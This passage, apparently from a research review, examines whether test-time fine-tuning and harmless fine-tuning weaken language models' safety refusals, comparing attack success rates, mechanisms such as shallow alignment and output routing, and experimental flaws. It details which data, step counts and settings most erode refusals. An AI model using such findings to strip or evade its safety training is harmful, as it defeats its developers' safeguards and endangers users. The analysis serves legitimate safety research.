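where $S$ is the average safety score after the training named in the subscript. A value of 0 means that the helpfulness training wiped out the gain, and 1 means that it did no damage. The average was 0.84 at both strengths of regularization that he tried, and individual results ranged from 0.64 to 1.05. The reverse order gave a very different result, as later safety training removed nearly all the gains in helpfulness.

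But safety on ToolEmu seldom means refusing. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's medication but doesn't give the new dose. A safe agent asks what the dose should be, and an unsafe one guesses. All four models did badly on such tasks to begin with, although their developers had already given them safety training. Plaut therefore presents the result as a separate line of evidence, not a contradiction of the work on chat models. He also couldn't rule out that his helpfulness training was too weak to change much. The experiment is a good reason to doubt that later training always undoes earlier safety training, but it provides little evidence about whether refusals survive.

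### Why the results differ

The choice of examples explains part of the disagreement, but studies that use similar data still differ. Wang, Hu and colleagues found no increase in Llama-3.1-8B's harmfulness after LoRA training on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples, whereas *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports an ASR of 75.4% for a Llama 3 model after full fine-tuning on 100. LoRA alone may not explain the difference, because the high figures of Wang, Zhang and colleagues all came from LoRA. When they switched Qwen3-8B to full fine-tuning, the riskiest group produced an ASR of only 11%, but they also cut the learning rate to a tenth, which may explain the drop.

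The starting model also matters. After He and colleagues trained four models on random Alpaca examples, the ASR was 13.0% for Llama-2-7B, 25.9% for Llama-3-8B, 28.8% for Llama-2-13B and 34.2% for Gemma 7B. These differences could come from how each developer taught its model to refuse. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that half of Llama-3-8B's replies to harmful requests began with the same few words. They argue that such a stock refusal is easy to learn and to overwrite because it has little connection to the request or to the rest of what the model knows.

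To test this, they taught models either stock refusals or replies that explained why the request was harmful, and then fine-tuned them further on harmless data. The models with explained refusals ended up safer in every pairing of model and safety data, but they had usually started safer too. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of harmful replies rose 26 points with stock refusals (from 49% to 75%) and 30 points with explained ones (from 29% to 59%). In another pairing, explained refusals held up better, with a rise of 26 points compared with 38 for stock refusals. The way a model learned to refuse may well affect how durable its refusals are, but harmless fine-tuning can still weaken them.

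The same behavior can look like a collapse or no change at all, depending on how it is measured. Qi and colleagues count only replies that score 5, the maximum, whereas Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues count those that score 3 or higher. An average score can also hide rare but serious failures. If 3% of replies score 5 and the rest score 1, the average is 1.12, almost exactly what Wang, Hu and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B after ordinary training. Searching for refusal phrases overstates failures instead. For the riskiest Alpaca examples of He and colleagues, it gave an attack success rate of 94.6%, compared with 71.0% from the judge.

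Together, the experiments support the first step of the argument, but they do not show that harmless fine-tuning usually ruins a model's refusals. The newest models tested are from the 2025 Qwen3 family, so it is also uncertain how the strongest models of late 2026 would respond.

### What a test-time update may lack

The fine-tuning runs that weakened refusals had several features in common that a test-time update may not share:

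- Many examples. Even the small sets of outliers that did the most damage in the experiments of Guan and colleagues had roughly 50 to 100 examples, and Alpaca has about 50,000. An update on the prompt alone has one. The ARC method of Akyürek and colleagues is closer to ordinary fine-tuning, with up to 250 practice puzzles, though they all come from the same original puzzle.
- Repeated passes or a long run. He and colleagues used five epochs and Wang, Zhang and colleagues used ten. Qi and colleagues used only one, but one pass through Alpaca takes roughly 400 gradient steps. The gap is not always wide, since the five epochs of He and colleagues came to just 25 steps, and some test-time methods take more than that.
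- Answers from someone else. People wrote Dolly's answers and an older OpenAI model wrote most of Alpaca's, so the trained model had to imitate an outside source that nearly always complied. Prompt-only training has no answers to imitate, and in test-time reinforcement learning the model writes its own. Retrieved passages and worked examples do bring in outside text, which makes those updates more like the fine-tuning that did the damage.

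## Why small updates reach refusal behavior

A test-time update may train on a single query for only a few steps, so the fine-tuning results carry over only if the same causes are at work. Researchers have three main explanations for why harmless text weakens refusals:

- Shallow alignment: a refusal depends mostly on the first few words of the reply, which are easy to change.
- Gradient conflict: some harmless examples move the weights in a direction that also favours harmful answers.
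- Output routing: the model still recognises a harmful request, but the last layers of the network no longer turn that recognition into a refusal.

More than one of these may be right, but they predict different things about short updates.

### Shallow alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mainly changes how a reply begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the harmful requests they tested. The base version of the model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers made each reply begin "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. With the same opening, the rate for the base version of Gemma 7B fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Text that opens with a refusal rarely goes on to give the forbidden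 instructions, and a model can learn this pattern from ordinary text.

They also measured where in a reply the aligned and base models differ. For a harmful request $x$ and a harmful answer $y$, they computed the KL divergence at each token position $k$:

$$D_k = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

$y_{<k}$ stands for the tokens of the harmful answer before position $k$. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model predicts the next token much as the base model does. When given the first ten tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful text 51.5% of the time.

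Harmless training can disturb these openings even if it contains no refusals. Chat models learn to begin ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the replies in many datasets start directly with the answer. When Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on chat summaries and database queries, the gradients were by far the largest on the first few reply tokens. After ten steps, the ASR had risen from 1.5% to 22.1% with the summaries and to 13.6% with the database queries. After more than 600 steps, it was 25.5% and 14.9% respectively, so most of the increase came in the first ten steps. They hypothesize that large corrections to the openings of ordinary replies also disturb the openings of refusals.

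One of their control experiments supports the emphasis on early steps. They raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps instead of starting at full strength. The final ASR fell from 23.4% to 3.8% for the summaries and from 15.4% to 3.3% for the database queries, and the model learned both tasks equally well. This doesn't show that the reply openings were responsible, because a gentler start protects every part of the model. (They also designed a training objective that restrains changes to the first five tokens.)

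Refusals that share a stock opening are not always fragile. Gemma 1.1 7B began 96.7% of its replies to harmful requests with "I am unable", yet training on the summaries raised its ASR only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Gemma's learning rate was a quarter of Llama 2's, which may explain why their results differed.

If shallowness were the main problem, teaching a model to refuse at later points in a reply should make its refusals last longer. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama 2 to break off harmful answers partway through, and report that it then lost less safety during harmless fine-tuning. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues also report a smaller loss in three base models, but the deeper training often left the models less safe before the harmless fine-tuning began. After that fine-tuning, the models were about equally unsafe with either kind of refusal. Those with deeper stock refusals gave harmful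 replies to 76%, 85% and 82% of requests, and those with ordinary stock refusals to 75%, 87% and 80%.

### Gradient conflict

The idea of gradient conflict comes from a simple approximation. Let $z$ be a harmless training example and $h$ a harmful request paired with a harmful answer. After one gradient step on $z$ with learning rate $\alpha$, the loss on $h$ falls by about

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta; h) - \mathcal{L}(\theta'; h) \approx \alpha\, \nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta; z) \cdot \nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta; h).$$

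If the right-hand side is positive, training on $z$ makes the harmful answer more probable. If it equals 0.02, one step multiplies the probability of the harmful answer by $e^{0.02}$, or about 1.02, and ten similar steps multiply it by about 1.22. That is too little to overturn a firm refusal, but it could lead the model to answer a request that it only just refuses.

He et al. used this approximation to find risky examples, but their first version failed. When they ranked Alpaca examples only by how closely their gradients matched those of harmful answers, the 100 closest matches led to an ASR of 46.6% and the 100 most distant to 53.1%. With Dolly, the ranking was backwards, at 4.9% for the closest and 47.9% for the most distant. The method worked once they also subtracted each example's similarity to refusals of the same requests. The 100 highest-ranked Alpaca examples then gave 66.5% and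 the 100 lowest-ranked gave 3.8%. A useful measure of conflict therefore has to compare an example's similarity to harmful answers with its similarity to refusals.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tracked the weights during training instead. They defined a "danger" direction as the change in weights produced by training on harmful answers, and a "safety" direction as the change produced by safety training. As Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, its weights moved steadily along the danger direction but hardly moved along the safety direction, so harmless training did not simply reverse safety training. The model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during most of the movement along the danger direction, then dropped below 1 as the movement slowed. This pattern suggests that very short updates might leave safety mostly intact, although Qi, Panda and colleagues found early damage in Llama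 2.

The newest support comes from Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*. They took Tulu 3, a collection of about 939,000 training examples, and removed the 20% whose gradients best matched those of unsafe replies. Training models on the rest reduced the success rate of an automated attack by up to 22%. Filtering with a language-model judge worked less well, which suggests that gradients contain information about risk that is not obvious from the text. However, the experiment tested resistance to an attack, and results might differ for plain harmful requests.

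*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), a paper on removing such conflicts during training, provides weaker evidence. It found that the gradients for the user's task and for safety pointed in opposing directions throughout training. But a quarter of the training data was harmful, so we can infer little from this about harmless updates.

### Measuring sensitivity with the Fisher matrix

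A small change in the weights can have a large effect if it happens to follow a sensitive direction. The Fisher information matrix measures this sensitivity:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)^\top\big]$$

A small weight change $\Delta\theta$ shifts the model's output probabilities by a KL divergence of about $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^\top F \Delta\theta$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix averaged over a set of prompts. If a model has only two weights, and $F$ has 100 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, moving the first weight by 0.1 gives a divergence of $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 100 \times 0.1^2 = 0.5$, while moving the second by the same amount gives 0.00005. Researchers call the first direction sharp and the second flat. In a real model, the eigenvalues of $F$ give the sharpness along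 its main directions. If the prompts are harmful requests, small steps in the sharp directions change refusals the most.

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that a few sharp directions dominate the matrix computed on safe replies. Training can reach those directions because it does not move weights at random, whereas a random change in billions of weights would almost certainly miss them. The researchers also proved that, under certain conditions, an update that initially avoids the sharp directions can curve into them, causing damage that at first grows with the fourth power of training time.

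Their experiments, which scored each update by its overlap with the sharp directions, only partly support this account. With full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the damaging datasets from the others, but the ones it identified contained harmful answers, bad medical advice or risky financial advice. It did not clearly flag 100 harmless Alpaca examples chosen with He and colleagues' method, the most relevant case for harmless updates. With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness.

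### Output routing

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues also use the Fisher matrix but reach a more specific conclusion. They argue that a model learns to represent harmful content before safety training, and that safety training teaches it to connect that representation to a refusal. In their account, harmless fine-tuning breaks the connection but leaves the representation in place.

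They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, along with versions they had given extra safety training. They trained each model on Alpaca examples for five epochs. With 100 examples and batches of 20, full fine-tuning took 25 steps. The table shows the percentage ASR, averaged over two random seeds.

| Model | Before | Full, 100 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
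|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, about 10,000 extra safety examples | 0.0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 67.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 57.9 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, about 10,000 extra safety examples | 0.0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 57.6 | 16.7 |

LoRA prevented most of the damage with 100 examples but much less of it with 5,000. The researchers also tried sharpness-aware training, which looks for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights shift slightly, but it helped less than LoRA. With 100 examples, the ASR was 63.3% for the original Llama model and 32.7% for Qwen. With 5,000, it was 68.5% for Llama and 60.3% for Qwen.

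To find out what had changed inside the model, Guo and colleagues looked at the point where it chooses the first token of its reply. They converted the internal state after each layer into a score for every possible token, then calculated the refusal–compliance margin:

$$m_\ell = \max_{t \in R} z_{\ell,t} - \max_{t \in C} z_{\ell,t}$$

Here $z_{\ell,t}$ is the score of token $t$ after layer $\ell$, $R$ is a set of tokens that typically begin refusals, and $C$ is a set that typically begin compliant answers. Suppose "Sorry" scores 12 and "Sure" scores 9 after the last layer. The margin is 3, which makes "Sorry" about $e^3 \approx 20$ times as likely as "Sure". If an update changes the scores to 12.5 and 14, the margin becomes −1.5 and "Sure" is about 4.5 times as likely as "Sorry", even though the score for "Sorry" has gone up.

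The fine-tuned Llama model behaved much like this. In response to harmful requests, its refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but its compliance score rose earlier and ended higher. This is good evidence that information relevant to refusing survived the update.

The evidence that the last layer is responsible is weaker. The researchers ran the fine-tuned model on a harmful request and replaced its internal state at the first reply position with the aligned model's state from the same layer. Replacing the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of the difference in margin, but hardly any computation remains after that layer, so this would restore the margin almost completely wherever the damage had occurred. Replacing earlier states had less effect, which is more informative because it suggests that the later layers had changed too. This comparison is still imperfect,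 since later layers also read the states at other positions, which still came from the fine-tuned model.

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) ran similar replacement tests on three models, each trained to refuse by three different methods. The effect on refusals peaked in the late layers every time, but the components involved varied. In Llama-3.1-8B, a single attention head in a late layer had the largest effect after one kind of training, and the last feed-forward block did after another. Even if refusals generally depend on late layers, they don't seem to depend on the same components in every model. They did not test what happens to these components during harmless fine-tuning.

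#### Sharpness in the final layer

Guo and colleagues also found that safety is concentrated in fewer directions than general knowledge. In the original Llama model, the sharpest direction in each weight matrix accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity on refusals, compared with 27% on science questions. Extra safety training reduced sharpness roughly a hundredfold across most layers. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, sharpness on refusals rose 11.2-fold in a feed-forward matrix of the final layer, but only 1.2-fold on science questions.

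These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers estimated the Fisher matrix from fixed refusal texts instead of replies sampled from the model. Suppose a model has one weight $\theta$ and refuses with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The gradient of $\log p$ is $1-p$, so the estimate is its square, $(1-p)^2$. If $p$ falls from 0.99 to 0.9, the estimate rises a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.01, while the true Fisher value, $p(1-p)$, rises only about ninefold. Weaker refusals may therefore be partly the cause of a large rise in measured sharpness, rather than its result. This effect would not explain why only the last layers became sharper while the middle layers became flatter, so the location of the change is better evidence for output routing than its size.

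#### Does the result rule out gradient conflict?

Guo and colleagues reject gradient conflict as the main cause because training on supposedly low-conflict examples also did severe damage. When they trained on the 100 Alpaca examples ranked lowest for conflict, selected by two methods, the attack success rate was above 52% for every version of Llama they tested. Random examples usually did more damage, so they conclude that conflict affects how severe the collapse is but isn't necessary for it.

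The test does not settle the question, because neither method reliably finds low-conflict examples. One method, as described, compares each example with harmful training data but not with refusals. This kind of ranking failed for He and colleagues, whose supposedly safest Alpaca examples gave an ASR of 53.1%. In the new experiment, the corresponding figure for the original Llama model was 52.7%. The other method, from Guan and colleagues, ranks examples by how unusual they are, not by how much they conflict with refusals. In the Llama model with the most extra safety training, the examples this method ranked lowest did more damage than random ones (70.6% compared with 63.4%). A fair test would use the two-sided ranking that brought the ASR down to 3.8% in Llama 2.

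#### Was the update gentle?

The update did considerable damage to the model's general performance. The run that raised the original Llama model's ASR to 75.4% also lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, from 68.6% to 55.0%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost nearly a third of its advantage over chance. An operator who saw such a drop would probably reject the update, and a test-time method that caused it would defeat its own purpose.

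General damage to the model can't explain all of the lost safety, though. Refusals seem more fragile than general knowledge. Qwen's MMLU score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%, while its attack success rate (ASR) reached 63.6%. The LoRA run with 5,000 examples is stronger evidence, because Llama kept an MMLU score of 65.3% but had an ASR of 44.8%.

The same scores weaken the case that LoRA itself protects against damage. With 100 examples, LoRA left Llama's MMLU score almost unchanged, at 68.2%, so it may have prevented damage simply by changing the model less. The LoRA runs also used a different learning rate and batch size, and the researchers did not compare how much each model had learned from the Alpaca examples.

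#### Recovery with ten examples

Refusals were easy to restore. Ten safety examples were enough to return the ASR to 0% after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Starting each reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also lowered the ASR without further training, from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with the most extra safety training and from 85.7% to 34.9% in one with only 256 extra safety examples.

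Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had kept what it needed to refuse. But Qi, Panda and colleagues got a similar effect from base models that had never had safety training, so starting a reply with an apology can make it safe even if there is no safety training left to recover. The ten examples could also have taught the model to refuse harmless requests. The researchers checked its general ability with multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, which would not reveal this.

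### Refusals as stock phrases

The link between harm and refusal might be weak because models learn stock refusals, which Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues consider easy to overwrite. They argue that a model learns such a refusal almost as if it were an arbitrary sentence. When they taught a model to answer harmful requests with either a fixed refusal or a fixed sentence on an unrelated subject, it learned each almost perfectly within about 100 steps. They also measured the size of the gradient that different replies would produce in the model's output layer. It was 58.6 for a fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed string and only 7.3 for natural replies that explained the problem with each request.

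This account fits well with output routing. If every harmful request leads to nearly the same sentence, the model needs only a narrow connection between recognising harm and producing that sentence, which a small update could break. The account also explains why ten examples can restore refusals, since a stock phrase is easy to learn and to relearn.

Unlike output routing, it also predicts that refusals tied to the content of a request should last longer. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues tested this by training two Llama-3-8B models on GSM8K, a maths dataset, with LoRA for roughly 700 steps. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 60.6% to 16.2% in the model with stock refusals, and from 67.7% to 34.2% in the model with explained refusals. Explained refusals lasted better, but about half of them still disappeared.

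The researchers also tested whether refusals that were more probable under the original model, as measured by perplexity, were better preserved. The correlation was moderate within each combination of model and safety data (0.49 to 0.67) but only 0.28 overall. This probability is therefore at best one of several factors in how well refusals are preserved.

### Predictions for one to ten steps on a single query

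None of these experiments updated a model on one query. Even in ten steps, Qi, Panda and colleagues used up to 640 examples, in batches of 64. The explanations still lead to different expectations for test-time training.

If shallow alignment is the main cause, the risk depends on whether the training text contains replies and how they begin. Worked examples that go straight to an answer, such as a grid of numbers, could weaken refusals within a few steps, especially if the learning rate starts at full strength. Training on the model's own attempts should be safer, because the model is already likely to begin that way. Training on the prompt alone should also be fairly safe, since it contains no reply. Yet in Antonelli and colleagues' prompt-only tests, one LoRA step sharply raised the ASR of Qwen2.5 7B. Shallow alignment can explain this only if training on the words of a request also changes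 how the model begins its reply.

Gradient conflict would make the damage vary from query to query. In ordinary fine-tuning, each step averages over many examples, so risky and safe ones partly cancel out. An update on a single query has no other examples to offset it, so some updates would weaken refusals while others strengthened them. For very small updates, the change in log-probability should be roughly proportional to the learning rate times the number of steps, so one step at a modest learning rate would rarely overturn a firm refusal.

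If output routing is the explanation, the subject of the query should matter less than how far the update moves the late layers. A few LoRA steps should usually do little harm, while full fine-tuning at a high learning rate could do a lot. Damage would first appear on requests where the refusal margin is already narrow. That fits Llama3 8B after two prompt-only steps, when most of the harmful replies came from a small group of requests, though gradient conflict could produce the same pattern. The jump in Qwen2.5 7B after one LoRA step is harder to explain, unless the learning rate was high enough to move the late layers substantially.

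Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by repeating the test-time update with one change at a time. They could leave the first few reply tokens out of the loss, choose queries by the two-sided gradient ranking, or freeze the last few layers. For a fair comparison, each version would have to improve the model's answers by the same amount.

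## Updates on the prompt and on augmented examples

Antonelli and colleagues (May 2026) provide the most direct measurement of refusals after a test-time update. In their clean-prompt condition, a model trains on a harmful request exactly as a user might type it, with no reply or extra examples, and then responds to that request.

### Training on the request

Each gradient step lowers the next-token loss on the request, excluding the special tokens that mark the start and end of a turn. After the last step, the updated model generates ten replies to the same request, and the program then restores the original weights.

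Antonelli and colleagues took 50 requests from AdvBench, a common collection of harmful requests, and ran the update with 1, 2, 5 and 10 steps on seven open chat models. With LoRA alone, this produced 1,400 updates and 14,000 replies. They repeated the experiment with 100 requests from JailbreakBench and with 48 requests about weapons and illegal drugs from Transluce, a research lab. The table shows ASR@10 as a percentage before any update and after the number of LoRA steps that gave the highest figure.

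| Model | AdvBench, before | AdvBench, highest | JailbreakBench, before | JailbreakBench, highest | Transluce, before | Transluce, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8 | 26 | 20 | 52 | 90 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 38 | 6 | 46 | 83 | 100 |
| Gemma 7B | 10 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 25 |
| Llama3 8B | 2 | 22 | 0 | 24 | 2 | 27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 16 | 0 | 29 | 19 | 85 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 25 |
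| Llama3 70B | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 4 | 17 | 5 | 23 | 30 | 52 |

Most individual replies to the AdvBench requests were still safe, but the average share of harmful replies rose from 1.2% to 8.0%, again at each model's worst step count. The models differed a lot. Qwen2.5 7B gave a harmful reply to one of the 50 requests before the update and to 19 after a single step. Llama3 8B went from one request to 11, while Gemma 7B went from five to four.

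Using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning gave little protection. For the five models that Antonelli and colleagues trained both ways, the highest ASR@10 figures on AdvBench averaged 22.0% with LoRA and 20.4% with full fine-tuning, up from 4.4% before the update. Gemma 7B was an exception, since full fine-tuning raised its ASR@10 on the Transluce requests from 6% to 75%, while LoRA raised it only to 25%. The two methods used different learning rates, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it is evidence against the idea that low rank alone preserves refusals.

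The two largest models showed little loss of safety on AdvBench and JailbreakBench. Antonelli and colleagues did not tune the settings for these two models, and they note that tuning might have increased the damage. With the same settings, deliberately harmful adaptation data did far more damage to all seven models, so the settings were strong enough to change how the large models answer.

Qwen3 32B was also less robust than its 2% on AdvBench suggests. It gave harmful replies to five of the 48 Transluce requests before the update and to between 10 and 12 after it, regardless of the number of steps. Llama3 70B never gave more than one harmful reply. The average increase on Transluce should be read with caution because it was uneven across models. The two Qwen2.5 models already complied with more than 80% of the requests, so their compliance had little room to rise, and Qwen3 8B alone accounts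 for over 40% of the increase.

The effect did not appear on Tinker, the commercial fine-tuning service. After five or ten steps on the prompt, neither Qwen3 8B nor the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS gave a single harmful reply to the 50 AdvBench requests. Qwen3 8B's ASR@10 had been only 2% at those step counts on the researchers' own computers. It rose to 16% there after one step with a high value for the factor that scales the LoRA addition, which Tinker doesn't let customers set. There is no local run of GPT-OSS for comparison. The result is reassuring about one service with its own defaults, but it is little evidence that large models in general are immune.

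### Limits of the clean-prompt experiment

Every training text in this experiment was a harmful request, so the update is not harmless in the strict sense. Antonelli and colleagues nevertheless conclude that test-time fine-tuning alone is enough to erode safety.

That conclusion needs a control that Antonelli and colleagues did not run, in which the model trains on a harmless question for the same number of steps and then receives the harmful request. If ASR@10 rose as much, weight updates in general would be the cause. If it hardly moved, the damage would come from training on the words of harmful requests, and an operator could avoid most of it by skipping the update whenever a filter flags the prompt. Training on one harmful request and testing on another would also show whether the damage extends to requests the model hasn't trained on. Antonelli and colleagues did run some updates on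 harmless text, but they don't report how the model replied to harmful requests afterwards. In their refusal tests on harmless requests, the model trained on each request and then answered that same request. They used their other harmless updates only to test a detector.

Taking the worst of four step counts for each model also inflates the rise from 4% to 17%. If the updates had no effect and each request had a 4% chance of producing a harmful reply in any one run, the highest rate from four independent runs would still average about 7%. Choosing the worst result could therefore account for roughly three of the 13 points. An operator has to pick one step count in advance, and the average did not exceed 13% at any single step count. That choice can matter a lot. On the Transluce requests, Qwen3 8B's ASR@10 was 85% after one step and 0% after five. Choosing the worst step count does not explain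 Qwen2.5 7B's rise from one request to 19.

A more serious problem is that an operator would not have chosen these settings. Antonelli and colleagues tuned the learning rate, rank and scaling factor for each smaller model and step count in a different condition, which aimed to produce harmful replies, and then reused those settings for the clean prompt. This could overstate or understate the harm from updates on the clean prompt, because the settings that do the most harm in one condition may not do the most harm in another. An operator would look for settings that improve the model's answers, but the experiment does not measure whether the updates improved anything.

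A useful update of this kind may not resemble the one in the experiment. Antonelli and colleagues illustrate training on the prompt with work on a different kind of network, whose hidden state is a set of weights that change as the network reads. Akyürek and colleagues describe that work as related to theirs but distinct. TLM, which trains an ordinary language model on unlabelled questions, would be a better test if run at settings that its developers found to raise accuracy.

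### An ARC puzzle, worked through

With augmented examples, the training text really is harmless. Take an ARC puzzle with four solved pairs of grids, $(x_1, y_1)$ to $(x_4, y_4)$. When Akyürek and colleagues hide the answer of pair $j$, the resulting practice puzzle is

$$d_j = \big(\{(x_k, y_k)\}_{k \neq j},\; x_j,\; y_j\big)$$

The three visible pairs can appear in six different orders, so four pairs already allow 24 practice puzzles. The program then applies a transformation $t$, such as a quarter turn, to every grid in a practice puzzle. The full training set is

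$$D = \bigcup_t \bigcup_j t(d_j),$$

and with the 20 transformations that Akyürek and colleagues list, it quickly reaches their cap of 250.

The model reads each grid as text, in rows of digits that stand for colours. A new rank-128 LoRA adapter is trained on $D$ for two epochs, with two practice puzzles per step. At the cap, this takes 250 gradient steps, 25 times as many as the longest clean-prompt runs. The loss covers the hidden answer and the answers of the visible pairs from the second onwards, but not the starting grids. The update raised an eight-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the public validation set from 18.3% to 47.1%, so people would have reason to use these settings.

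Before any test-time update, Akyürek and colleagues trained all the weights of instruction-tuned Llama models on synthetic puzzles, for up to 16,000 steps with 32 examples in each. The update therefore starts from a model that already differs from the aligned one its developer released. If training on puzzles weakens refusals, much of the damage may happen before the first query arrives, and discarding the LoRA addition would not undo it. A safety test would have to separate the effects of the two stages.

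A newer ARC system is even less like a chat model. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) uses a four-billion-parameter model and trains a new rank-256 LoRA adapter on 128 transformed copies of each puzzle. The model's vocabulary has 16 tokens, including the ten colours, a line break and some markers. It can write neither dangerous instructions nor a refusal, so its ASR would be zero whatever the update did. In the same study, two general reasoning models scored 44.0 and 56.7 on hidden puzzles by thinking at length, while the best setup of the 16-token model averaged 33.1. Refusals therefore matter less for ARC itself than for chat models that use the same kind of update on other tasks.

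Akyürek and colleagues also tried this on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 reasoning tasks such as matching brackets, ordering adjectives and recommending films. For each task, they trained a Llama 3.1 model on 40 shuffled versions of ten solved examples, which raised its average accuracy from 50.5% to 57.8%. They did not train the model on puzzles beforehand. Accuracy rose further when all the tasks shared a single LoRA addition, although sharing had lowered accuracy on ARC.

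The benefit of sharing an update across queries matters for safety because it gives operators a reason to keep the same update for many queries, some of which may be harmful. When each grid puzzle gets its own update, the updated model only answers a question about grids.

### Predictions from the format of the answers

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured refusals or harmful replies after an update on harmless augmented examples. Any prediction has to be based on results from ordinary fine-tuning on similar data.

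The closest match is probably a dataset in which each question has one correct answer in a fixed format. In *Do as I do (Safely)*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat for one epoch on each of seven such datasets, including multiple-choice questions, sentence completions and the GSM8K maths problems. They used the prompt format usually recommended for each dataset. On one set of harmful requests, the model's ASR was 0% before training and stayed there after training on any of the seven. On another set, the ASR started at 19% and fell after training on each dataset. They trained GPT-3.5 on only one of the datasets, and its ASR rose from 0% to 0.19%.

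Eiras and colleagues contrast these results with the damage that Qi and colleagues found after training the same Llama model on Alpaca and Dolly, but the comparison is rough because Qi and colleagues used different requests and a different judge. The maths results also conflict with those of He and colleagues, who got an ASR of 41.0% after training on only 100 GSM8K problems. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) likewise reports that the ASR of Llama 2 and Mistral models rose after training on GSM8K, on code, and on SST2. The answers in SST2 are just labels for a sentence's sentiment, so even a fixed answer format doesn't guarantee that the model will keep refusing harmful requests.

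Repetition may explain part of the disagreement over GSM8K. Eiras and colleagues went through all 7,473 problems once, whereas He and colleagues went through their 100 problems five times. An ARC update is closer to the second, riskier case, since it makes two passes through at most 250 variants of a single puzzle.

However, a large number of steps is not necessarily dangerous. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary Alpaca examples for 250 LoRA steps, as many as in the longest ARC update, without harming it.

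Shallow alignment suggests some risk, because the answer to a grid puzzle starts directly with digits. But the model learns to begin this way after prompts that consist of grids, which it can do without changing how it begins its reply to a question in English. Something like this may have happened in the experiments of Eiras and colleagues. The prompts in BIG-Bench Hard are in English, like most harmful requests, so if updates on augmented examples do weaken refusals, the effect is more likely to appear after training on text tasks than on grids.

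### Predictions from similarity

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) argues that fine-tuning weakens refusals more when the new data resemble the data used to train the model to refuse. By that reasoning, coloured grids should be among the safest training data.

To test the idea, they taught a Llama 2 base model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, using 5,000 safety examples that were either similar or dissimilar to a later task. They then fine-tuned the model on that task. Before this fine-tuning, all of the models had harmfulness scores of about 7%. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the score was 44.7% with similar safety data and 39.7% with dissimilar data. After fine-tuning on SAMSum, a set of chat summaries, the scores were 39.0% and 35.7%. Similarity therefore raised the final score by three to five points, while harmless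 fine-tuning raised it by around 30 points or more in every case.

The largest gap that Hsiung and colleagues report, 10.33 points, comes from runs in which they also mixed safety examples into the task data. When models learned from only 1,000 safety examples, the one that did worst after training on Alpaca had learned from randomly chosen examples, which doesn't fit the theory. Low similarity probably helps a little, but an operator shouldn't rely on it.

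The same paper also gives a reason to worry about augmented copies. Hsiung and colleagues sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters based on Llama-2-7B-Chat's internal representations of the examples, then trained the model on 100 examples from one cluster. They report that this was 15.7% more damaging than training on the 100 riskiest examples of He and colleagues, and a cluster from Dolly gave a similar result. They attribute the damage to overfitting, which they say happens when training examples are too alike. Transformed copies of one puzzle are extremely similar, so training on them could cause the same problem.

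However, the Alpaca cluster consisted of questions that ask for lists, and He and colleagues had already found that answers in list form weaken refusals. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the examples' similarity from that of their format. Augmentation is also partly meant to prevent overfitting by making the model learn a rule that holds across rotations and colour swaps instead of memorising one grid.

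### A cheap experiment that nobody has published

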